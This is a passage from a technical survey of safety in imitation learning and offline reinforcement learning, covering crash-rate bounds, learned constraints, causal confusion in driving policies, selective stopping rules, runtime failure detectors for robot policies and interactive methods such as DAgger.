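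The product makes the estimate very unstable on long tasks. Suppose the recorded policy chooses between two actions by coin toss at every step, and the new policy always chooses the first. Over 20 steps, only about one recorded attempt in a million matches the new policy, and that attempt gets a weight of about a million. If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, the recordings contain no match for a policy that acts differently there.

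The probability of a rare disaster is even harder to estimate. If no recorded attempt contains a crash, this formula estimates the probability of a crash as exactly zero for every policy, even one that always crashes. The alternative is to run the policy in a learned dynamics model, but the Simulation Lemma guarantees a reliable estimate only if the model is accurate in the states the policy visits.

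In practice, engineers therefore usually have to test policies on the real system to choose one. If an engineer tries 20 settings 25 times each, and every attempt has a 2% chance of failure, about ten of the 500 attempts will fail. A safety pilot or a speed limit can make those failures less harmful, but engineers can take the same precautions with a learner that explores.

*Safe policy improvement* avoids some of this testing by changing the recorded behavior only where there are enough data to justify it. One version, baseline bootstrapping, counts how often each action appears in each state. If an action appears fewer times than a set threshold, the new policy keeps its recorded probability. The remaining probability goes to the other action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the threshold is 50, and the recorded policy chose three actions 600, 390 and 10 times in some state. The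 new policy still chooses the rare action 1% of the time, and chooses the common action with the higher estimated value the other 99%.

The usual guarantee is that, with high probability, the new policy's expected return is at most slightly below the recorded policy's. Simão extends this to cases where the learner has to estimate the recorded policy from the data, such as records of how people managed crops. Simão also shows that the method can need orders of magnitude less data if each state variable depends on only a few others.

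This is probably the best available answer to whether a policy is ready, because it gives a reason to trust the policy before anyone has tried it. But "safe" here means only that the average return is unlikely to drop much. The method also needs variety in the recorded behavior. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, every alternative has a count of zero, and the method returns a copy of the expert.

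### Average return and the chance of a catastrophe

García and Fernández use an example from Heger to show why a good average is not enough. Two policies have expected returns of 311 and 310, apart from a later reward that is the same for both. The worst outcome is 44 under the first policy and 310 under the second. A learner that maximizes average return will choose the first. A learner that plans for the worst case would choose the second, but García and Fernández report that a method of this kind was extremely pessimistic in a later test.

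The best defense of the claim that a clone is about as safe as its expert comes from the theory of behavior cloning. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues holds for any reward, including one that is −1 for a crash and 0 for everything else. If the clone disagrees with the expert in at most a fraction $\rho$ of attempts, then

$$P(\text{clone crashes}) \;\le\; P(\text{expert crashes}) + \rho.$$

So a clone of a safe expert is nearly as safe as the expert, provided that $\rho$ is small compared with the acceptable crash rate. By the earlier bound for policies that do not randomize, reducing $\rho$ to one in a thousand would take about 700,000 demonstrations in the example of a table with 1,000 states and two actions. With continuous controls, the clone never matches the expert exactly, so the bound provides no assurance.

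The expert's own crash rate is also uncertain. If each attempt fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent attempts without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is compatible with a clean record at the 95% confidence level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{\log 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand clean demonstrations are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, or three crashes per thousand flights. The same formula gives the 11% mentioned earlier for the 25 helicopter landings. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million clean attempts.

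This calculation must include every attempt. If a team discards the flawed ones, as the Stanford group did when it kept the best five of about ten, the rest are weak evidence of how often the pilot fails. Even a complete count of the expert's successes can bound only the expert's failure rate. The helicopter landings are more useful evidence on this point because the learned controller flew them.

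Another way to learn about an expert's safety is from accident statistics, which may cover millions of trips by similar drivers. Near misses are also informative, since a pilot who always keeps the rotor speed far above the danger level is probably safer than one who barely keeps it above that level. But measuring a margin of safety requires knowing where the danger begins.

### What recordings of success leave out

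A car traveling at 100 km/h and 10 meters from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. To describe such cases, let $h(s)$ be −1 if state $s$ is safe and positive if a failure has occurred. A state is *feasible* if some policy can avoid failure from there on:

$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{t \ge 0}\, h(s_t) \;\le\; 0.$$

Here $s_t$ is the state $t$ steps after $s$. A learner that can estimate $V$ can maximize reward in feasible states and focus on limiting the damage in infeasible ones.

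Keswani and colleagues use this approach in FOCAL, an offline method that also keeps its actions close to the recorded ones. At run time, FOCAL generates several possible actions and discards those it predicts to be unsafe. They tested it on 26 simulated driving and robot tasks, each with a limit on the total penalty for unsafe steps per attempt. FOCAL and an earlier method, FISOR, met the limit on all 26 tasks, while a policy cloned from the full dataset met it on none.

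These results give limited assurance of safety. The limits allow an average cost of 5 or 10 per attempt, so a policy counted as safe may still break the rules regularly. The averages come from three training runs with 20 test attempts each. On one driving task, FOCAL's average cost was 65% of the limit, but costs varied so much between runs that at least one must have exceeded the limit. A policy with no violations in its 20 attempts could still have a failure rate of up to 14%.

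More importantly, the training data included unsafe attempts, which a set of good demonstrations would not include. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a baseline clone trained only on attempts that stayed within the limit. Xue and colleagues tested something similar by removing all unsafe samples from the data for 17 simulated tasks. They then added their own method, PROCO, to FISOR.

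| Trained without unsafe samples | Tasks within the limit | Average cost (limit = 1) | Average reward (best recorded = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0 of 17 | 4.44 | 0.36 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 of 17 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

FISOR did worse than plain cloning because its data contained no examples of danger, so it optimized only for reward. On the driving task CarButton1, its cost was 28.01 here, compared with 0.26 in the tests by Keswani and colleagues, whose data included failures. However, the test was harsh because the remaining data could still include the moments leading up to a violation, which a careful expert would have avoided.

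PROCO supplies the missing information from outside the data. A language model turns a written description of the danger into a program that labels states as unsafe, and is instructed to make the program stricter than the description. The researchers check that the program catches 100 known unsafe samples and does not reject too many safe ones. PROCO then uses a learned dynamics model to simulate what might happen after recorded states, and keeps the simulations that end badly as examples of failure.

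This greatly reduced violations, but the policy also earned much less reward. The method requires people who can describe the danger in advance and supply some examples of it. The simulated attempts also had to be short on the navigation tasks, where longer ones made the policy less safe because the model was less accurate.

### Inferring what the expert avoids

An expert's choices may reveal a danger that nobody can describe. Suppose a driver who wants to save time always goes around a field, even though driving across it would be quicker. A learner that knows the driver's goal can infer that the shortcut is forbidden. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* does this systematically by looking for behavior that would earn more reward than the expert's and inferring a constraint that rules it out.

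In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that a constraint learned from expert demonstrations cannot separate states where failure has happened from states where it has become inevitable. A safe expert never enters either kind, so forbidding both leaves the expert's best policy unchanged. Under ideal conditions, the learned constraint covers both.

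A constraint learned from safe demonstrations is useful on the expert's own system, because it shows where the danger begins. But that boundary depends on the system's dynamics. A car that brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs 25 meters to stop from 20 meters per second, so safe demonstrations never show it going that fast within 25 meters of a wall. A truck with half the braking power needs 50 meters, so it could obey the constraint learned from the car and still crash.

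Most methods of this kind also have to explore to find the tempting behavior. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, explain that the main offline alternative, ICSDICE, avoids exploration only by using recordings from policies that may have broken the constraint. Their own method, CF-KKT, learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. It fits a dynamics model, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and simulates the results. If a changed sequence earns more reward than the original, CF-KKT labels it forbidden, because a perfect expert would have chosen it if it were allowed.

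In four simulated mazes, the area shared by the predicted and true unsafe regions averaged 71% of the area covered by either for CF-KKT, and 43% for ICSDICE. On five simulated robots, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations. Unsafe steps in a 1,000-step attempt fell from 87.5 to 2.8 on one four-legged robot and from 82.3 to 15.3 on another. These are large improvements, but the policies were still less safe than a demonstrator who never breaks the constraint.

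CF-KKT also depends on a known reward and a nearly perfect expert. If a pilot merely overlooks a better maneuver, it may classify that maneuver as dangerous. In another test, the learner was given the form of the constraint and only had to estimate the position of a boundary. Its estimates were close on three of four systems. On the fourth, where the demonstrations were a worse fit for the assumption of an optimal expert, it put the boundary at −2.05 instead of −3.0, an error that happened to be on the cautious side.

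Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, compared learned policies with their human teachers. For each of four simulated tasks, they recorded 40 demonstrations in which people controlled a robot from a keyboard without any violations. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to recognize states like those in the demonstrations and lowers the estimated value of all others, which favors actions that lead back to familiar states. It does not infer an explicit constraint. The table gives the average safety cost per attempt.

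| Task | Human demonstrators | Reward alone, no demonstrations | Adversarial imitation | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0 | 49.2 | 44.8 | 34.2 |
| PointCircle2 | 0 | 392.2 | 34.0 | 29.3 |
| CarButton1 | 0 | 299.3 | 98.2 | 70.1 |
| CarPush2 | 0 | 245.4 | 88.0 | 57.2 |

Using the demonstrations, SafeQIL reduced cost by 30% to 92% compared with a policy trained on reward alone, but no learned policy's cost came close to the demonstrators'. SafeQIL also earned less reward than the demonstrators on three of the four tasks, and its average reward was negative on the two car tasks. Two methods that, unlike SafeQIL, infer an explicit constraint had even higher costs than the reward-only policy on PointGoal1, although one of them reduced the cost to 5.5 on PointCircle2.

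SafeQIL trains in the simulator, so it had chances to correct its mistakes that a purely offline learner would not have had. The results do not measure how safe a behavior clone would be, but they are strong evidence against assuming that a policy will be as safe as the demonstrator it learned from.

### Hazards that no demonstrator met

A learner that explores under safety constraints can learn about places the expert never went. In the cart task, Dyna-SAuR's initial data were far from the goal, so it had to enlarge the region where its model was reliable before it could get there. An offline planner with a strong uncertainty penalty would have had to stay near the initial data, and one with a weaker penalty would have had to rely on untested predictions.

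This advantage was smaller on a more complicated system, a simulated walking robot whose state has 17 numbers. The reliable region grew less, and performance stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited in how efficiently it explores such systems.

Dyna-SAuR can also recognize only the failures that its designer has defined. If the definition covers only falling over, the robot may learn which slopes are too steep, but it will not learn to avoid stepping on a power cable. An expert's demonstrations might reflect that rule even if nobody had thought to write it down. Dyna-SAuR accepts initial data from any policy, including an expert's, but it has no step for inferring rules from those data, so a designer would still have to add the cable to the definition of failure.

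## Situations the demonstrations do not cover

In behavior cloning, a policy's mistakes can lead it into situations missing from its data, where it makes more mistakes, a problem called compounding error. The environment can also change, as when a car trained on dry roads meets snow. Or the policy may have learned to respond to a cue that accompanied the expert's actions in the recordings but did not cause them. This is especially hard to notice because the policy can still predict the expert's actions in held-back recordings extremely well.

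### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a thought experiment in which two identical neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, while the second has to learn to brake for pedestrians. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well, even though it has less information.

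Suppose a driver brakes for 20 consecutive steps out of every 200, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" predicts 198 of the 200 actions correctly, missing only the first step of braking and the first step after it. A rule that brakes for pedestrians but starts and stops two steps late gets 196 right, so training favors the rule based on the light. On the road, a car following that rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

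Extra observations can make imitation worse when they reveal the previous action, as speed, past positions and earlier camera frames all do. In the demonstrations, the previous action was the expert's and was usually still right one step later, so the policy can learn to repeat it. In use, the previous action is the policy's own, so the policy can end up repeating its mistakes. De Haan and colleagues tested this by printing the previous action as a small number on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, a network trained with the number predicted held-out demonstrations better than one trained without it, but earned less reward when it played.

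Wang and colleagues compared driving policies trained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past path as an input.

| Policy | Prediction error on held-back recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past path | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied too much to be convincing alone, but the distances and interventions point the same way.

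### Finding or removing the wrong cue

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network on randomly masked inputs, so that it contains a policy for every subset of the inputs, which makes 16,384 policies for 14 inputs. The learner then chooses which inputs to keep by running some of these policies and comparing their total rewards, or by asking an expert about states where the policies disagree. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough. But the method needs more than a fixed set of demonstrations, and on a real car the trial runs would include policies that brake only when the light is on.

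Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the diagnosis. They see no hidden cause to discover, because the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments observes every relevant variable. In the numerical example, the light rule makes two mistakes every 200 steps and the expert's rule makes none, so a learner that can represent the expert's rule will choose it over the light rule once it has enough data. On this view, the learner adopts the light rule only when data are scarce or it cannot match the expert exactly, and the damage comes from feedback between the policy's actions and its later inputs.

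If the learner can represent the expert's policy, Spencer and colleagues recommend plain cloning with more data, which did very well on the usual benchmarks. If it can't, a good simulator is enough as long as the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner will reach. Their method, ALICE, runs the learner in the simulator to find out which states it visits, then adjusts the training on the recordings to match. The gap between the learner's performance and the expert's then grows only in proportion to the horizon. If the expert never visits some of those states, the learner needs further help from the expert. This case seems more likely where safety is the concern, since dangerous states may be missing from the recordings, as skids are from a careful driver's.

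*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. If the camera can't show the hazard, more recordings won't teach the learner to brake for it. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that cloning would fail in this case even with infinite data.

Some remedies need no access to the environment during training because they assume that the designer already knows which cue misleads the policy. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), for example, addresses policies that repeat their previous action. This problem is common, but such remedies don't help with a cue that nobody suspects.

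Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe causal confusion as a persistent problem in imitation learning, because each instance has needed its own fix and no fix has been shown to transfer. They encountered it while training a small network to correct a large robot policy. An operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the network learns the difference between the operator's action and the large policy's.

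Giving the network the large policy's intended action as an input makes the correction much harder to learn. Suppose the policy outputs 10.0 cm as the gripper position and the operator changes it to 10.5 cm. The network can produce the correction of 0.5 cm by predicting 10.5 from the camera image and subtracting the 10.0 it received, but this requires learning the operator's whole task instead of a small adjustment. Guo and colleagues prove that training with this input is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, so more data would not remove the problem. Without the input, their method raised a robot's success rate at plugging in a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%, using two hours of human data. The operator kept correcting the robot during those hours, so this too was interactive learning.

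### Inventing mistakes and recoveries

If the demonstrations don't show how to recover from mistakes, a learner can also train on artificial recoveries. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, did this at Waymo, a self-driving car company, after finding that about 60 days of recorded driving were not enough for plain cloning. Their policy takes a top-down drawing of the road and traffic, along with the car's past path, and outputs a path for the car to follow. A network given the past path can learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, so they hid the past path in half of the training examples.

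To create a mistake, Bansal and colleagues took the car's position at the midpoint of a recorded stretch of driving, moved it by up to half a meter in each direction, and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path from the recorded start, through the new point, to the recorded end, so that the second half showed the car recovering. Some of these paths hit other cars or left the road. The researchers kept them and added penalties for both. They also switched off the reward for imitation in a random half of the examples, so that the network would not learn to copy a crash.

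In 20 simulated tests, the car started off-center on a curved road. The plain clone never recovered, a clone trained with the artificial paths recovered in half of the tests, and the full method recovered in all of them. When the car had to pass a parked vehicle, the full method collided in 10% of tests and the other versions in about half. Yet the plain clone had the lower error on ordinary recorded driving. This mismatch has persisted since 2018. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between recent cloned planners' offline scores and their driving in photorealistic simulators.

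With this method, engineers make up both the disturbance and the recovery, whereas noise injection records a real expert's corrections. Nobody has to drive badly, but the recovery is an engineer's guess at what an expert would do. The method is also harder to apply to camera input, because redrawing a scene from above is much easier than producing the images a displaced car would have recorded.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, solved the image problem by reconstructing recorded streets in three dimensions. They moved the car by up to 2 meters sideways and 20 meters along the road, let the surrounding traffic react, and rendered new camera images. The correct response came either from a human trajectory that led back toward the recorded path or from a rule-based planner with access to the exact position of everything. Adding such data to 100,000 real scenarios improved all three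 types of planner tested. On a benchmark of difficult scenes scored out of 100, a diffusion planner's score rose from 27.5 to 32.6 and the best planner's from 41.9 to 48.0. These gains may somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the second stage of the benchmark uses images rendered with the same technique.

Examples that only led back to the recorded path stopped helping sooner than examples from the rule-based planner, which explored more widely. The most useful data therefore reflected the planner's own rules for good driving, and a policy trained on that data partly imitates the planner. *PGDG* (2026) generates artificial recoveries for two-armed robots around a single demonstration and checks that they obey the laws of physics.

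### Stopping instead of guessing

Artificial data cover only the changes an engineer has thought of. Goel, Pei and Wang's *Learning When to Stop* instead lets the policy give up when its data no longer determine what to do. The learner has ordinary demonstrations from a training environment, but its recordings of the same expert in the new environment contain states and no actions. Goel and colleagues give the example of dashcam footage from another city, which shows where expert drivers went but not how they steered.

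The result is a *selective policy*, meaning a policy together with a rule for when to stop. It should meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** in the training environment, it stops in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts.
- **Soundness:** in the new environment, its expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's cost over the same period by at most $\varepsilon$.

A policy that always stops is sound but useless, and one that never stops is complete but unsafe.

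When the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic, Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows:

1. Keep every candidate policy that matches all the recorded actions.
2. Choose any one of them to run.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small set of rivals from the same candidates.
4. Run the chosen policy until at least one rival would take a different action, and stop there.

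Suppose every recorded stop happened at a junction with both a stop sign and a painted line. "Stop at signs" and "stop at lines" then fit the data equally well. At a junction where snow hides the line, the two rules lead to different actions, so the learner no longer follows its policy. It doesn't need to work out which cue was right.

If the learner stopped whenever any candidate policy disagreed with its planned action, it would always stop before departing from the expert, because the expert's own policy is among the candidates. But with millions of candidates, at least one would probably disagree in almost any unfamiliar state, so the learner would hardly ever act.

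A few rivals are enough. Suppose an opponent draws one candidate at random from some distribution, and the learner draws $K$ rivals from the same distribution. On any given recording, the learner stops too late only if the opponent's candidate departs from the running policy before any of the $K$ rivals does. By symmetry, each of the $K+1$ draws is equally likely to be the earliest, so this happens with probability at most $1/(K+1)$. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that there is a way to choose rivals at random that gives the same bound against *every* candidate, including the expert's policy, even though the learner doesn't know which one that is. With 100 rivals, the chance of stopping too late on any given recording is below 1%, however long the task and however many candidates there are.

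Completeness follows from the counting argument for behavior cloning, which applies to each rival because every rival matches all the demonstrations. A small set of rivals will therefore seldom cause a stop in the training environment.

Let $|\Pi|$ be the number of candidates, and suppose there are $n$ demonstrations from the training environment and $n$ recordings from the new one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and for large enough $n$, the stopping rate in training and the excess cost in the new environment, as a share of the largest possible cost, are both at most

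$$6\sqrt{\frac{6k\log|\Pi|}{n}}, \qquad k = \lceil \log_2(5/\delta) \rceil.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, $k$ is 7. If $\log|\Pi| = 20$, there are about 485 million candidates. For the bound to be 6%, the square root must be 0.01, which requires $n = 6 \times 7 \times 20 / 0.0001$, or 8.4 million trajectories from each environment. Tuning the more general theorem behind this formula reduces the requirement to roughly two million recordings and 200,000 demonstrations. If the environment did not change, the earlier bound for behavior cloning would require only about 380 demonstrations to keep disagreements with the expert to 6% of attempts.

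Much of the 8.4 million comes from loose constants in the proof. However, Goel and colleagues show that the rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as much data in the worst case. The theorem shows that a learner can be protected against an arbitrary change in dynamics, but it does not give a practical estimate of how much data is needed.

They also tested a simplified version against three rival methods, using 30 demonstrations. After a stop, an expert that had trained in both environments took over. The table shows how much this handover closed the gap between a plain clone and the expert.

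| Task | Change in the new environment | Gap closed | Stops in the training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

These are good results from little data, but the careful choice of rivals contributed less to them than one might expect from the theory. SeqRejectron clearly beat three randomly picked rivals only on Pendulum. The rivals' ability to disagree mattered more. On BipedalWalker, rivals trained to differ from the running policy on the new recordings closed 51% of the gap, while ordinary clones trained on resampled demonstrations closed 16%. In one version of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training state, so the clones never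 disagreed and the learner never stopped.

### A car can pull over, but a helicopter can't

Goel and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car that learned on dry roads, meets a blizzard and pulls over. A helicopter could be halfway through a flip when a rival disagrees. The policy has flown perfectly until then, so its excess cost is zero and the soundness condition holds. But the helicopter is upside down with no controller, and without lift it will fall almost five meters in the first second.

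The guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the stop, because soundness includes only the costs before it. Stopping is safe when some available fallback can avoid a failure from the current state, and SeqRejectron doesn't check whether one exists. Even the car needs a fallback that works in the new conditions, since pulling over in a blizzard means steering and braking on ice.

Goel and colleagues also analyze a version in which the expert takes over and penalties are counted over the whole attempt. This assumes that the expert can take over at any moment without penalty. The Stanford group's safety pilot could nearly do that, but only by watching every flight with a hand on the transmitter. A late handover can also be worse than letting the clone continue, as it was in Space Invaders with a different expert.

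A designer might instead require all the rivals to agree on the entire flip before the helicopter starts it. The learner would then need to predict the states the flip will pass through, but its dynamics model may be wrong in the same conditions that make the check necessary.

The algorithm also needs those recordings of the expert in the new environment. Dashcam footage of snow exists because people have already driven in snow, but nobody can supply footage of a truly new situation. The theory also doesn't limit how often the policy stops after a large change, so it might stop in nearly every attempt. If the best candidate departs from the expert in 1% of attempts, extra data can't reduce the bounds below the order of 10%.

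### Detecting failures as they happen

A failure detector monitors a policy while it runs and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. Many detectors need no recordings from the new environment. They compute a score at every moment, such as how unusual the camera images are, and compare it with a threshold.

Researchers often set the threshold by *conformal prediction*. For example, an engineer might record the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and use the largest as the threshold. The highest score in a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it will exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) gives this kind of guarantee. The guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs, but a detector that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it, so researchers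 have to measure by experiment how many failures a detector catches.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results. Its detector learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image normally changes after a given sequence of commands, then scores how far the actual change differs from the normal one. On four surgical tasks, two simulated and two on a real robot, the main version used the wrist camera to catch 95.6% of failures, with false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Averaged over four training runs, the figures were 93.4% and 4.7%.

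Suppose a policy fails in 1% of attempts. In 10,000 attempts, the main version's detector would catch about 96 of the 100 failures and raise about 250 false alarms. That would make the policy much safer if someone could respond to every alarm. But on average the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began, which may be acceptable for a robot holding tissue but is too late for a helicopter in a flip. The researchers also caused 230 of the 320 test failures themselves, for example by forcing the gripper open, and natural failures may be harder to catch.

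Detection is less reliable for *vision-language-action models*, general-purpose robot policies that build on models trained on images and text. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two warning signs, unusual activity in the policy's last layer and successive plans that contradict each other. Like the method of Huang and colleagues, it requires no examples of failure. On the same real-world task with cups, its area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.93 for one policy and 0.63 for another. One difficulty is that a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar state and can fail in a scene that looks normal.

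Conformal thresholds become unreliable when conditions change, which is when a detector is most needed. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested an existing detector on a real robot arm facing clutter, new objects and different lighting. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. For one policy, the detector scored 0.41, and training and calibrating it on deliberately altered scenes and instructions raised this to 0.54. But more than half of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.73. For the other policy tested on the arm, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every run.

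Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set the alarm threshold to limit both missed failures and false alarms. They count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes before it happens. On familiar tasks, both limits held every time their procedure certified a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of the time for other detectors. On tasks absent from the calibration data, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of certified cases, compared with at most 21% for the other detectors.

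One group of researchers annotated 3,180 robot runs, marking when each failure began, and trained a detector on the moments leading up to it. *FailureSpot* (2026) also relies on people who inspected runs frame by frame to find the first clear deviation. Good demonstrations contain no failures, so someone has to let the policy fail, in a simulator or on a real robot, before this kind of detector can learn to warn of them.

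## What is gained by asking the expert or trying the policy

A failure alarm helps only if something better than the policy can take over. For a robot, this is usually a person. A person who is present while the policy runs can also teach it by showing what to do in the states where it goes wrong.

### Labels for the learner's own mistakes

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the standard way to do this. As Ross and colleagues described it in 2011, it works as follows:

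1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains a policy on the recordings, as in behavior cloning.
2. The learner runs this policy on the system.
3. The expert names the right action for every state that the policy reached.
4. The learner adds these states and answers to all its earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the learner keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

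If an early policy lets a helicopter tilt, the next dataset contains tilted helicopters together with the pilot's corrections.

The benefit depends on what one mistake costs. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert does everything after it. Suppose the learner flies the first $t$ steps and the expert flies the rest. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the learner errs at that step, and then it adds at most $u$. Moving it all the way from the start of the attempt to the end therefore adds at most

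$$u\,e\,H,$$

where $e$ is the learner's error rate on the states it reaches itself. With $e = 0.001$, $H = 100$ and mistakes that each cost two points, this comes to 0.2, compared with 10 from the $eH^2$ bound for cloning. If one slip ruins the rest of the attempt, $u$ is about $H$ and the advantage disappears.

A low error rate is hard to achieve because the states change with every new policy. Pooling the data solves this by making each new policy the one with the lowest loss over all earlier rounds. For suitable loss functions, the average loss of such a sequence approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, so at least one policy in the sequence must do about that well on its own states. The number of rounds required grows roughly in proportion to $uH$. The bound is only useful if some policy in the class can handle the states from all rounds, including the bad ones.

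Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game where a kart drives on a track floating in space, with a human expert supplying the steering. Cloning did not improve with more laps of data because the expert's laps were all much alike. DAgger collected one lap of data per round, and its policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after 15.

The kart-racing game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. A real car would get no such help, and in DAgger the learner's bad actions are carried out, because the expert labels them without preventing them. Ross and colleagues do let the expert control a random share of the steps, which shrinks each round, but an expert who takes over at random moments offers little protection against a crash. In a Super Mario game with stages about 4,250 units long, this shared control raised the average distance slightly,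 from 2,980 to 3,030.

### Who holds the controls

*HG-DAgger* (2018), for "human-gated" DAgger, lets a human expert decide when to take over from the policy. When the expert sees the policy enter an unsafe region, they take control, steer back to safety and hand control back. The learner trains on the expert's actions during these interventions. These labels are likely to be better than ones given while the policy is in control, because people judge an action more easily when they feel its effects. But safety during training depends entirely on the expert, who has to watch constantly and react fast enough.

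*Robot-gated* methods use an automatic test to decide when to ask a person for help. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) lists several, including a classifier that predicts unsafe states and disagreement within an ensemble of policies. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) combines a state's novelty with an estimate of its risk, to use a limited number of interventions where they matter. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) instead uses a general-purpose model that scores progress on the task to decide when to call the person.

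García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simple rule for when a learner should hand control of a simulated hovering helicopter to an existing controller. The learner stored state-action pairs and treated a state as known if it was close enough to a stored one. In any other state, the controller flew the helicopter, and the learner stored the controller's action. After enough flights, the learner could hover without crashing. A clone that stored every pair from 15 of the controller's flights, and always used the action from the nearest pair, crashed consistently.

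An automatic gate can also fail to trigger when the policy needs help. *WISER-RL* (2026) measures the policy's uncertainty as the expected disagreement between two action sequences drawn from it at random. When a smoothed version of this score crosses a threshold, a GPT model takes over for the rest of the attempt, so no person has to be present. If every draw gives the same actions, the score is zero, even when those actions are wrong.

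When the person takes over also affects what the policy can learn. An early takeover is safer but records only a small correction, while a late one records a fuller recovery from a worse position. *TimelyDAgger* treats this as a choice about which data to collect. *BlenDAgger* (2026) avoids a sharp switch of control by blending the person's action with the policy's. *SteerUMI* (2026) removes the robot from the correction stage. People record corrections with handheld devices in situations that count as unfamiliar to the policy, so no robot has to carry out the policy's mistakes.

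### Matching the expert's return with a small network

DAgger's extra trouble would be hard to justify if plain cloning did as well. Foster and colleagues show that cloning with the log loss removes much of DAgger's theoretical advantage for learners that can represent the expert's policy. Viano and colleagues show that the advantage returns for learners that can represent only the expert's *value function* $Q_E(s,a)$, which is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert to the end.

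A value function can be much simpler than a policy. Suppose a driver passes parked trucks on the left or the right depending on the truck's color, and both ways are equally good. A policy that copies the driver must recognize colors, but the value function doesn't depend on them. Viano and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which any class of policies containing every possible expert must be exponentially large, while a class of value functions with only two parameters covers every expert.

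Their algorithm, OVI, starts from an exact formula for the learner's shortfall:

$$U(\pi_E) - U(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q_E(s_t, \pi_E) - Q_E(s_t, \pi)\,\big].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state that the *learner* reaches at step $t$, and $Q_E(s, \pi)$ is the average of $Q_E(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ might take there. The shortfall is the sum of how much worse the learner's choices are than the expert's, along the learner's own path. OVI learns one step of the task at a time:

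1. It runs the steps it has already learned to reach step $t$ many times, and asks the expert what to do in each state it finds there.
2. Beginning with a policy that acts at random at step $t$, it searches its class for the value function under which the expert's answers beat this policy by the most.
3. It shifts the policy's probability toward the actions that this function rates highly, and searches again.
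4. After many repetitions it averages the policies and moves on to step $t+1$.

The expert's true value function is in the class, so if no candidate in the class shows a large gap between the expert and the learner, the true gap must be small.

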